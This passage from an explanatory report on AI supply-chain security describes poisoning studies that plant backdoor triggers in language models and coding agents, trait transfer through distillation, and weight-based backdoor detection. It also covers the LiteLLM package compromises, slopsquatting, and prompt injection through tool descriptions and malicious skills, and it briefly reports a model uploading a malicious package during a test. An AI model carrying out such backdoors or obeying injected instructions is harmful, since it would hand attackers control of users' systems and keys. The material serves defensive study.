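A fault can also be deliberate. Laboratories train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Attackers can plant harmful examples in this training data, which is called poisoning. They often want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or name.

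Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. That made big models look safer, because an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage of a bigger dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether bigger models do take more documents to poison.

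Researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

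The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely ones. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 poisoned documents, no attack succeeded. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

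Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected it.

The gibberish experiment has clear limits. Producing nonsense is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and the models were much smaller than the best current ones. The researchers also didn't give them the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training another model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. According to Anthropic's own account, getting 250 documents into a laboratory's training data is harder for attackers than writing them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could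 make that page longer.

### The 2026 follow-up with agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and realistic later training, both of which the earlier study had left open. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes commands for a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

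One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear in the ordinary work of people at that company, so an attacker would not have to plant anything once the agent was in use. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 ordinary requests containing such paths and let it try each request 32 times. The 4-billion-weight agent wrote the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of the requests, and in about half of all single attempts. The smallest agent wrote it at least once for 13.1% of the requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the success rate for the largest agent was only 10.5%.

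Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On a standard set of requests without the trigger, none of the trained agents wrote the harmful command.

However, these results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for an agent. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 250, Hu and colleagues got no successes in any run. Their documents were short, though, at about 200 tokens each against 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent wrote the command for 1.4% of requests. Models also differed when the number of documents and the trigger were the same. With 50,000 documents, a 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8%, while a 4-billion-weight model trained on more text reached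 only 0.8%. These were single training runs, and results varied a lot from run to run.

Later training does sometimes remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one during fine-tuning by poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents (92.0% before and 91.3% after), probably because the clean examples in the first case taught refusal, which the backdoor undermined, while those in the second had little to do with computer commands. If so, a deployer's fine-tuning on insurance letters would probably not remove a backdoor that concerns something else.

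### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Companies often train a small, cheap model (the student) on the output of a bigger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. An insurer might have a big model extract sums from 100,000 old letters, then train a small one on the results to do the same. Even if the insurer checks the sums first and the dataset looks clean, it can still pass on a trait of the teacher.

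Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a teacher model to answer everything in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies containing nothing but numbers, so the data contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the teacher model had produced for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they didn't.

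It is odd that adding clean data made the effect stronger, and Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Let *a* be how strongly the student connects German with number lists, and *b* how strongly it connects German with Michael. The lists made for Michael involve both, so all the student can learn from them is

*a* + *b* = 1.

The equation has many solutions, and training seems to tend toward those in which *a* is large and *b* is small. In a conversation about something else, only *b* matters, so Michael gets an answer in English. The clean lists have no Michael and no connection with German, so *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and Michael gets an answer in German.

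The same thing happened in experiments without a teacher. When the researchers trained a model on outdated bird names given to Michael, 8.1% of its answers to him sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When they added modern bird names given to other users, the figure rose to 71.9%. In a more worrying test, they trained a model on examples of cheating on small tasks under a system prompt that said to care only about passing the grading script. Adding examples of honest answers under a normal prompt raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers under the cheating prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

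A buyer might reasonably test training data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. The 5,000 German lists would pass this test, because they become harmful only when combined with other data, which may itself be harmless and come from someone else.

There is good evidence that such hidden transfer is fragile. Nief and colleagues, whose model also learned a preference for wolves from number lists, found that the effect peaked at certain LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. They couldn't produce it in Llama 3.1. Clarke and colleagues used LoRA for their language models, so the German result may depend on it too. When they trained all the weights of a small image classifier, clean data again strengthened a backdoor, but the poison in that experiment was visible as wrong labels.

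How readily a backdoor passes from teacher to student also depends on how much of the teacher's output the student sees. According to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a backdoor that affected refusals passed weakly or not at all when the student learned from the teacher's text, but could pass substantially when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. The insurer's small model would learn only from extracted sums, which is safer.

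Data from an unsafe model may look clean to a person but be easy for a program to recognise. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that student agents picked up unsafe habits from a teacher's records even after a filter had removed the unsafe actions. But a simple classifier based on word counts could tell the unsafe teacher's records from a normal model's every time. The unsafe teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, and the normal model's about 65.

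### Why reading the weights isn't like reading code

If a programmer hid a rule in the insurer's base codebase that approved every claim mentioning a certain phrase, the code would contain that phrase or a disguised form of it. A reviewer might miss the rule, but once they found it, they could point to the line. A model's weights have no such line, because training spreads a behaviour over many numbers, most of which also help with other tasks and none of which is labelled with its purpose.

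Anyone with the files can calculate exactly what the model does with a given input, but it is difficult to work backwards from a bad output to the inputs that would cause it. Testing every possible trigger is impractical. Hu and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which makes about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. At a million tests a second, checking them all would take about 110 years.

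Researchers have found shortcuts for detecting simple backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model or knowing whether it has a backdoor. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The result is impressive because the researchers fixed the method before they built the test backdoors. But the two models had only about 360 million weights each, and the overall ranking failed on models trained to hide the trigger, though traces of it remained in individual parts of the weights.

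Other detectors subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and look for suspicious patterns in the difference. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that one such method worked well on standard tests, but that the clean models in those tests did ordinary tasks, and none had a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. An insurer might fine-tune a model to reply in Welsh whenever a letter contains a Welsh policy number. In the weights, that rule could look much like the German backdoor. A detector might therefore struggle to tell the two apart, as pickle scanners do with innocent and malicious uses of `getattr`.

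Many methods also assume that the trigger is an explicit, narrow phrase. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises them for this and for generalising poorly to backdoors that spread misinformation. The "anthropic" trigger, however, was a broad pattern that worked equally well on file paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents.

Subtraction can also miss a backdoor that came from poisoned data in the original model's training. Both models then have the backdoor, so it largely disappears from the difference. The insurer could confirm that the company that fine-tuned its search model added nothing bad and still have inherited a backdoor from the original. Checking a digital signature on the files wouldn't help, because it shows who published them, not what the model learned.

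A backdoor in the insurer's search model could at worst omit the right clause or return the wrong one when a letter contains the trigger. The same kind of fault in an agent that can run commands could give an attacker control of the computer.

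## Software packages around the model

A backdoor in the insurer's search model can affect only what the model returns. The gateway library is ordinary code that the team could read line by line, but it runs with nearly all of the product's access. In 2026 attackers twice planted malicious versions of LiteLLM, the real gateway library mentioned earlier, in the places where programmers download it. They used a different route each time, and the developers' repairs after the first attack didn't stop the second.

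### What a gateway can reach

LiteLLM turns requests for more than 100 language models into a single format, according to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd*. A team can import it into its own program or run it as a proxy, a separate server that passes requests on to the providers. The proxy keeps the provider keys in a database and records what each of the company's programs spends, so the company can change models or limit spending in one place. But a thief who gets into the proxy can take all the keys. Some thieves use stolen keys and cloud accounts to run AI models at the owner's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking".

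A gateway can leak keys or waste money without any attacker. LiteLLM's incident reports for 2026 describe a bug, dated 18 March, that could copy access keys in plain text into logs, where anyone with access to a company's monitoring tools might have read them. In July, an update broke prompt caching for people who used Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service. Caching lets a provider reuse its work on the unchanged beginning of a long conversation and charge less for it. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that used the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The replies were still correct, so only the cache figures and the bill showed the problem.

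### March 2026: the security scanner

LiteLLM's developers publish each version through a build pipeline, which automatically tests the code, packages it and uploads it to PyPI. One step ran Trivy, Aqua Security's program for finding security flaws in software. On 19 March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP took over one of Aqua Security's automated accounts and published a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also compromised 75 of the 76 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines. A pipeline that requested an older version by its label could therefore have received the malicious code too.

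*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three causes of the attack: LiteLLM's pipeline did not specify a version of the security scanner Trivy, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing new versions of LiteLLM were stored there permanently. The scanner needed none of those passwords but could read them all. Trend Micro concludes more generally that security tools in a pipeline have the same access as the tools that publish the software.

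At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 straight to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline. They had hidden their code in the file that runs the proxy. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8, which also contained a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python looks for `.pth` files whenever it starts and runs certain lines in them, so this file could act inside any Python program on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Both versions searched for cloud passwords, database passwords and access keys, encrypted what they found, and sent it to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's. The source code on GitHub never changed, so reviewing it there would have revealed nothing wrong.

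According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked both compromised versions after about 40 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) puts the time at two hours or more, and LiteLLM told users to distrust anything they had installed before 16:00. The shorter figure seems more likely because CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* gives a similar one, reporting 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

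A mistake by the attackers helped expose the malware, which kept starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that nobody would have noticed it otherwise. That is probably too pessimistic, since Sonatype reports that its automatic scanner blocked the two versions within seconds of publication. But Sonatype sells the scanner, and the block protected only its customers.

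A team could install a malicious version of LiteLLM through another package that depends on it. CryptoSlate counts 2,337 such packages on PyPI, 88% of which would have accepted the malicious versions. If the insurer had used one of those packages and pinned only its direct dependencies, a fresh installation during those 40 minutes could have brought in the malware.

The compromise didn't affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle that contains the program and everything it needs to run. LiteLLM built the image from a list of exact package versions and didn't use the compromised packages from PyPI.

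Nobody knows how many organisations lost keys. In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's caveat that these figures are reconstructed exposure and need independent verification. They estimate how many could have received the malware, which is a much larger group than those that lost something.

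### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

By the end of March, LiteLLM had changed its passwords and built a new pipeline, which it describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2*. The new pipeline ran security scans in a separate environment, handled releases from a separate code repository, and signed every Docker image. It uploaded to PyPI using short-lived credentials, so there was no longer a permanent password to steal.

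The second attack began with a mistake on 27 May. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (LiteLLM, 2026), somebody published a settings file containing the master key to one of the company's internal tools. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file, and listed the keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key. Anyone who had already copied the file could still use that key, which went on working for four and a half months.

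The tool was an experimental platform for AI agents that propose changes to code on GitHub. To do that, the agents needed a GitHub access token, which works like a password. The company could have given them a token limited to proposing changes, but the platform held one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to get into the platform and took the token. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when they use this type of token.

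The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's pipelines that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker next wanted to make the release repository fetch its package from a malicious source. The repository's rules required an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

The remaining safeguard was a rule that an engineer had to start each release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started a release with one engineer's stolen token and approved it with another's. LiteLLM points out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. It thinks the attacker used the two engineers' tokens because that left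 fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

| 21 October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40 | The pipeline publishes the malicious version 1.107.0 |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff find out |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops offering the version |
| 13:41 | The security company Socket publishes a warning |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

The Docker images stayed up longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. That left 39 minutes in which readers of Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) could have avoided an image that was still available.

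The new malware also used a `.pth` file to run whenever Python started (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Microsoft, 2026). Its targets included passwords saved in web browsers and the provider keys in the proxy's database (KIberblick, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, 2026). For the insurer, those provider keys would be the keys to every hosted model it uses.

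The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised package (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud accounts could run. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in. The number of victims is certainly lower than 49,000, because one automated pipeline can download the same package many times a day, but the stolen accounts show that there were some.

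### Why the repairs after March didn't help

The March attackers stole a password and uploaded their files from outside, while the October attacker took control of the release process. In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Most of the earlier repairs protected the pipeline from outsiders, but the October attacker had an owner's token and could act as an insider.

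| Repair after March | What it prevents | Why it didn't help in October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for scans and releases | A poisoned scanner reading the publishing passwords | The attacker didn't come through a scanner |
| Short-lived credentials for PyPI | Uploads with a stolen password | The real pipeline did the uploading |
| Signed Docker images | Images made outside the pipeline passing as official | The pipeline signed the malicious image |
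| Docker version labels that nobody can move | Replacement of an old image under its old label | The attacker published a new version |

A user who checked the signature on the October image would have found it valid, because a signature shows only who published a file.

The repairs helped somewhat, because they forced the attacker to switch off the release repository's protections, which LiteLLM describes as the noisier approach. That should have given the staff a chance to notice, but they learned of the attack only after publication. An immediate alert to several people whenever somebody disables those protections might have helped more than adding another protection, since an owner can switch protections off.

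The staff could have stopped this attack much more simply by revoking the master key in May, when they already knew it had leaked, or by giving the agents a token that couldn't change the release repository. After the attack, LiteLLM began revoking all its tokens. In November it also stopped signing releases with a stored key.

### Pinning, waiting and patching

The malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes in March and 103 minutes in October. Whether a team installed one depended mostly on how often it asked for the newest version. Suppose the insurer's pipeline rebuilds the claims assistant once a day, at a random time, and always installs the latest LiteLLM. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so its chance of getting the malware was

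40 / 1,440 ≈ 2.8% in March and 103 / 1,440 ≈ 7.2% in October,

or roughly 10% over the year. If it rebuilt every hour instead, the chance was about 67% in March, and in October it was certain to get the malware. A pinned version would have reduced the risk to zero both times.

Pinning protects only if the pin refers to something fixed. KIberblick reports that in October the attackers' image appeared on Docker under the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. Even `main-stable` is an alias, like the model names that providers point at new versions, though a team could easily mistake it for a cautious choice. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) recommends pinning by digest, a hash that no longer matches if the image changes.

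Pinning a package to one version also keeps out security fixes. LiteLLM checked version 1.82.6, the last one before the March attack, and listed it as free of malware. Many careful teams must have stayed on it. But it had several security flaws, and *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that some of them were fixed in version 1.83.0. The most serious of these let an attacker get past the login, but only if the team had turned on an optional feature.

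A worse flaw, an SQL injection, remained until version 1.83.7. Without logging in, an attacker could type database commands into a field where the proxy expected a key, and the database would run them. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* quotes a security specialist who said the attackers "went straight after API keys and provider credentials" rather than scanning at random. A team that had pinned version 1.82.6 to protect its keys from the March malware could therefore still lose them through this flaw.

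Waiting a few days before each update is a compromise. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a delay for the packages in LiteLLM's own pipeline, to leave time for someone to investigate each new version. A rule that accepted only versions at least seven days old would have protected the insurer in both attacks. It would probably have protected LiteLLM in March, because the poisoned Trivy was five days old when the attackers used the stolen passwords. It wouldn't have helped LiteLLM in October, when the weakness was its own leaked key.

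| How the insurer gets LiteLLM | March malware | October malware | SQL injection flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version from PyPI at every build | At risk for 40 minutes | At risk for 103 minutes | Closed at the next build |
| One exact version, never updated | Safe | Safe | Open for good, in the versions affected |
| Newest version that is at least seven days old | Safe | Safe | Open for up to a week after the fix |
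| Official Docker image, label `latest` | Safe | At risk for 160 minutes | Closed at the next download |
| Official Docker image, pinned by digest | Safe | Safe | Open until the team changes the pin |

Attacks began within 36 hours, so a team that waited a week to update could have left the proxy exposed for five and a half days. The actual exposure would have been shorter, because LiteLLM released the fix before it published the description of the flaw. SC Media also mentions a setting that turned off certain error logs and so closed the route to the flaw. A team could change that setting the same day and install the new version after its usual wait.

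A waiting rule can delay the fix for an ordinary bug while still allowing the buggy version. PyPI removes malicious versions, so they are gone by the time the week is over, but buggy versions usually stay available. LiteLLM 1.91.0, the update that broke prompt caching, was in use by 4 July, and LiteLLM fixed the fault on 10 July in version 1.91.2. A pipeline with a seven-day rule would have rejected 1.91.2 until 17 July. In the meantime, it could well have installed 1.91.0, which was old enough to pass the rule.

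Delaying updates as a precaution can also mean missing bug fixes. One of FutureSearch's engineers was the first to flag the March malware, and afterwards the company usually stayed a release or two behind on LiteLLM. About two months later, its billing stopped working after an update. The billing program recorded that it had found no cost data and then exited normally, so it raised no alarm. LiteLLM's developers had fixed the problem three weeks before the update, but FutureSearch had chosen an older version and never looked at the one with the fix.

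Security companies scan new packages on PyPI as they appear, without installing them in a real product, so they can find malware before it has any victims. Waiting a week to install a new package can therefore help even if every team does it. Some people object that waiting works only because others don't wait, since without early victims nobody would discover the malware. Waiting fails against malware that nobody finds in time, like the code hidden in event-stream.

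The case for fast patching has become stronger in 2026. On 14 and 15 October the technology press urged LiteLLM's users to patch at once. Woollacott (2026) reported in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that the flaws gave attackers full administrator control. The malicious version came out on 21 October. A team that installed the fix on 15 October and pinned it was safe from both the flaws and the malicious version, but a team that responded by turning on automatic updates would have been exposed to the malicious version.

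LiteLLM (2026) argues that a public patch can give attackers with AI agents an immediate "blueprint", since they can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. It has therefore opened a private registry, where it releases fixes for the most severe flaws before publishing them. Organisations that use the registry can patch before the fix is public, but everyone else still gets the fix at the same time as attackers. The problem is pressing because LiteLLM expects to release a series of fixes over three to four weeks, now that the security firm Trail of Bits has finished examining its code.

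For the claims assistant, the best policy is probably to pin everything by digest, wait a week before installing ordinary updates, and have a person decide within a day whether to install each security fix. That person should ask whether an attacker could reach the flaw. An SQL injection flaw in the gateway is much less urgent if only the insurer's server can connect to it than if it is open to the internet. Security fixes shouldn't skip the week's wait automatically, because an attacker who controls a release can label it a security fix.

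Using fewer packages removes some of these decisions. In May 2026 a separate attack poisoned more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, one of which was the official library for calling the models of the French company Mistral. LiteLLM also calls Mistral's models, but through a general-purpose web library, so the attack didn't affect it.

### How coding agents choose packages

AI agents increasingly choose which packages to install. Suppose a programmer at the insurer asks a coding agent to enable the assistant to read scanned letters. The model writes code that begins by naming the packages the code needs. It produces those names from patterns in its training text, unless the agent also looks something up. The agent then installs the packages with a command such as `pip install`. If the command doesn't specify a version, pip normally installs the newest compatible one. The programmer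 may check only whether the letters now appear on the screen.

Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of this. It compared the packages named in 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, written by 16 models, with the real ones in the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented, and there were 205,474 different invented names in all.

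A package name invented by a model does no harm by itself, because the installation fails with an error. It becomes dangerous if an attacker registers the name first and puts malware behind it, which is called slopsquatting. For this to work, the attacker has to guess which names models will invent. Spracklen and colleagues took a sample of prompts that had produced invented names and reran each one ten times. They found that 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten runs. An attacker could therefore collect names by asking a popular model ordinary questions.

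These rates come from models of 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo and CodeLlama, which wrote code without trying to install anything. They are weak evidence of how often a current agent invents a package name, and even weaker evidence of how often it installs one. An agent that tries to install an unregistered package sees an error and can correct itself. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. A rule that rejects new packages would catch a name registered last week, but an attacker could register the name and wait until the package no longer counts as new.

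Version numbers are a more ordinary problem. A model's training text ends on some date, and the version numbers it has seen most often are older still. If a model whose training text ends in early March 2026 were asked to add a gateway to the claims assistant, it might write `litellm==1.82.3`. That is a real version, and it passes LiteLLM's own check for malware, but it contains the SQL injection flaw. Nobody had published the flaw by early March, so the training text could not mention it. The code would work, and every test of the assistant would pass. If the model left out the version number, the agent would get the newest release, which during those 103 minutes on 21 October was the malicious one. The example shows how an agent can go wrong with or without a version number, but not how often agents do.

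People make the same mistakes, as FutureSearch's choice of an old version shows, but an agent can make them faster. It may also add a package to solve a problem that a person would have solved with ten lines of code. However, an agent can look up every package's age, latest version and known flaws before installing anything, if its instructions require it. Few programmers would do this every time, because it is tedious.

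Agents have become part of the supply chain in other ways. The October attack on LiteLLM went through a platform for coding agents. The platform held a token with far more access than the agents needed. Anthropic (September 2026) disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test.

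The insurer can let its agents propose changes to the list of pinned versions but not install anything outside that list. The pipeline then automatically rejects any package that is only days old or any version with a published flaw. It passes the rest to a programmer, who has to approve any package that is new to the product. The same rule should cover packages that a skill tells the agent to install.

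## Plugins, tools and skills for AI agents

In the claims assistant described so far, the insurer's own code controls when the payment plugin is called. If the team lets the hosted model control this instead, the assistant becomes an agent.

### One payment, step by step

The plugin gives the agent a tool called `pay_claim`. A tool is a function that the model can request by name. The supplier describes this one as "Pays an approved claim" and lists the fields `policy_number`, `account` and `amount`. The insurer's program copies this description into the model's input, along with the system prompt and the letter about the burst pipe.

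The model writes a short reply that names the tool and fills in the fields, with `"amount": 1200` for a claim of £1,200. The program reads the reply and calls the payment service with the insurer's access key, so the service receives an ordinary request from a paying customer. The service returns a line such as "Payment 88213 queued", which the program adds to the model's input. The model then writes its next reply, which may be another tool call.

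| Step | How it can fail without an attacker | How it can fail with one |
|---|---|---|
| The description enters the model's input | It doesn't specify pounds or pence | It contains extra instructions for the model |
| The model chooses a tool | Two tools seem to fit the letter | A malicious tool's description claims that it suits every job |
| The model fills in the fields | It mistakes the plumber's deposit for the sum claimed | The letter tells the model to pay into a stranger's account |
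| The tool runs | The supplier has renamed a field, so the call fails | The tool also sends the letter to the attacker |
| The result returns as input | The model takes "queued" for a failure and pays again | The result contains instructions for the next step |

Unlike a renamed field, a changed unit may not produce an error. Suppose `pay_claim` has always taken pence, so the model writes 120000 for £1,200, and the supplier then switches to pounds. If the supplier also updates the description, the model may adapt on its next call, which an ordinary program would never do. If the supplier forgets, the model follows the old description and the tool pays £120,000. The insurer's own system prompt can cause the same mistake if it still contains an example in pence.

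Overlapping tools create the same kind of entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described in 2015. If the plumber is still waiting for payment, the letter might fit either `pay_claim` or a second tool called `pay_contractor`. Adding a third tool can change how often the model picks each of the first two, even though nobody has edited them.

### The Model Context Protocol and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and may run on the team's own machine or the supplier's. The agent requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and fields. To use a tool, the agent sends the tool's name and the filled-in fields, and the server runs it and returns the result. A payment company can therefore write one server for all kinds of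 agents, where it once needed a separate plugin for each.

The agent usually gets the list from the server while running, so the supplier can change a description at any time without changing the server's address. For the insurer, this is much like requesting a hosted model through an alias.

A skill tells the agent how to do a job, which may involve several tools. Zavodchik, a security researcher at Akamai, explains that the agent loads only a skill's short description at first and reads the rest when it needs it. This leaves more room in the model's input, but a vague description can keep the agent from ever opening the right skill. Loading skills only when needed also means that a team can test its assistant on a hundred letters about burst pipes without once running the skill for storm damage.

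Suppliers have begun to bundle skills with the settings for MCP servers. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for such bundles that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Anysphere and Vercel published on 6 August 2026. Red Hat (2026) points out that a skill may invoke a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the installation. In the coding-agent plugins that Red Hat examined, all these parts had the user's full permissions, and none ran in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

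### Why text becomes a dependency

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show which parts come from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and providers train their models to give these parts different authority. This training makes a model more likely to obey the part with more authority, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this weakness.

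The SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM had a similar cause, but programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database never treats the value as a command. Today's language models have no such separate channel. The assistant's job also makes information and instructions hard to separate. A policyholder who writes "please pay this into my new account" gives the insurer both in the same sentence. The assistant should act on some of these requests, but others may come from fraudsters.

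Any text that an agent may act on is a dependency, even though no requirements file lists it. Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for agents, counts skills, tools, MCP servers and any content from the internet as part of an agent's supply chain. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case that supports this broad definition. Programmers often put a made-up web address in an example. The security company Manifold found that some of these addresses, which appear in about 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 skills, now lead to real sites that redirect visitors to scams. The people who wrote those skills presumably meant no harm, and the skills may have become dangerous without anyone editing them.

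Agents tend to follow a malicious skill once they have it. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports a test by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 skill files written to cause harm. The attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% of the time on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The gap suggests that the choice of agent matters, but most attacks succeeded on both. The test didn't measure how often people install such files.

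### The June 2026 demonstration

On 22 June 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR, another company that sells security for agents, published an account of an experiment with a skill called `brand-landingpage`. The skill interviewed users about their brand and then built them a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR's researchers said preparation took under an hour. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compared their account with the traces the experiment left on GitHub.

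The skill file contained an instruction for the agent to set up Google's tool by following the documentation at a link, which is ordinary advice for a new tool. The file had no malicious code, but the link led to a site owned by AIR.

AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub marketplace with 156 skills and around 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes". The marketplace accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared under the marketplace's star count (The Hacker News, 2026). *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA marked the skill safe and that AIR advertised it on Instagram. AIR later changed the page behind the link to get agents to collect the user's email address, and deliberately made it do nothing worse.

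The submission, the review and the skill file are public, and the file was still in the marketplace when Hoppe wrote about it in September. The best-known figure, that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, is less certain because it comes from AIR, which has a product to sell. The demonstration would be nearly as worrying if the skill had reached far fewer agents.

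A review covers a skill as it is that day, but an agent that uses the skill later follows whatever the link leads to by then. Neither pinning the skill nor scanning the file again every morning would have helped, because the file and its hash stayed the same when AIR changed the linked page. Hoppe adds that each instruction in the file would be good practice in an honest skill, so a stricter reader would have had little to object to except the address. A team could save copies of the linked pages and have its agent read those, but would have to review them again whenever Google changed Stitch.

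SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of those sources are probably legitimate documentation. A skill described by the antivirus company ESET is more alarming for an insurer, because it gives an agent a credit card and its author can change the skill's behaviour at any time.

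TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers have also used delayed changes against real users, copying existing skills and only later adding code that steals passwords and keys.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning should at least protect a plugin's own code. Developers usually track that code with Git, a program that identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. A marketplace can review one commit and publish its hash, and the agent is then supposed to install exactly that commit.

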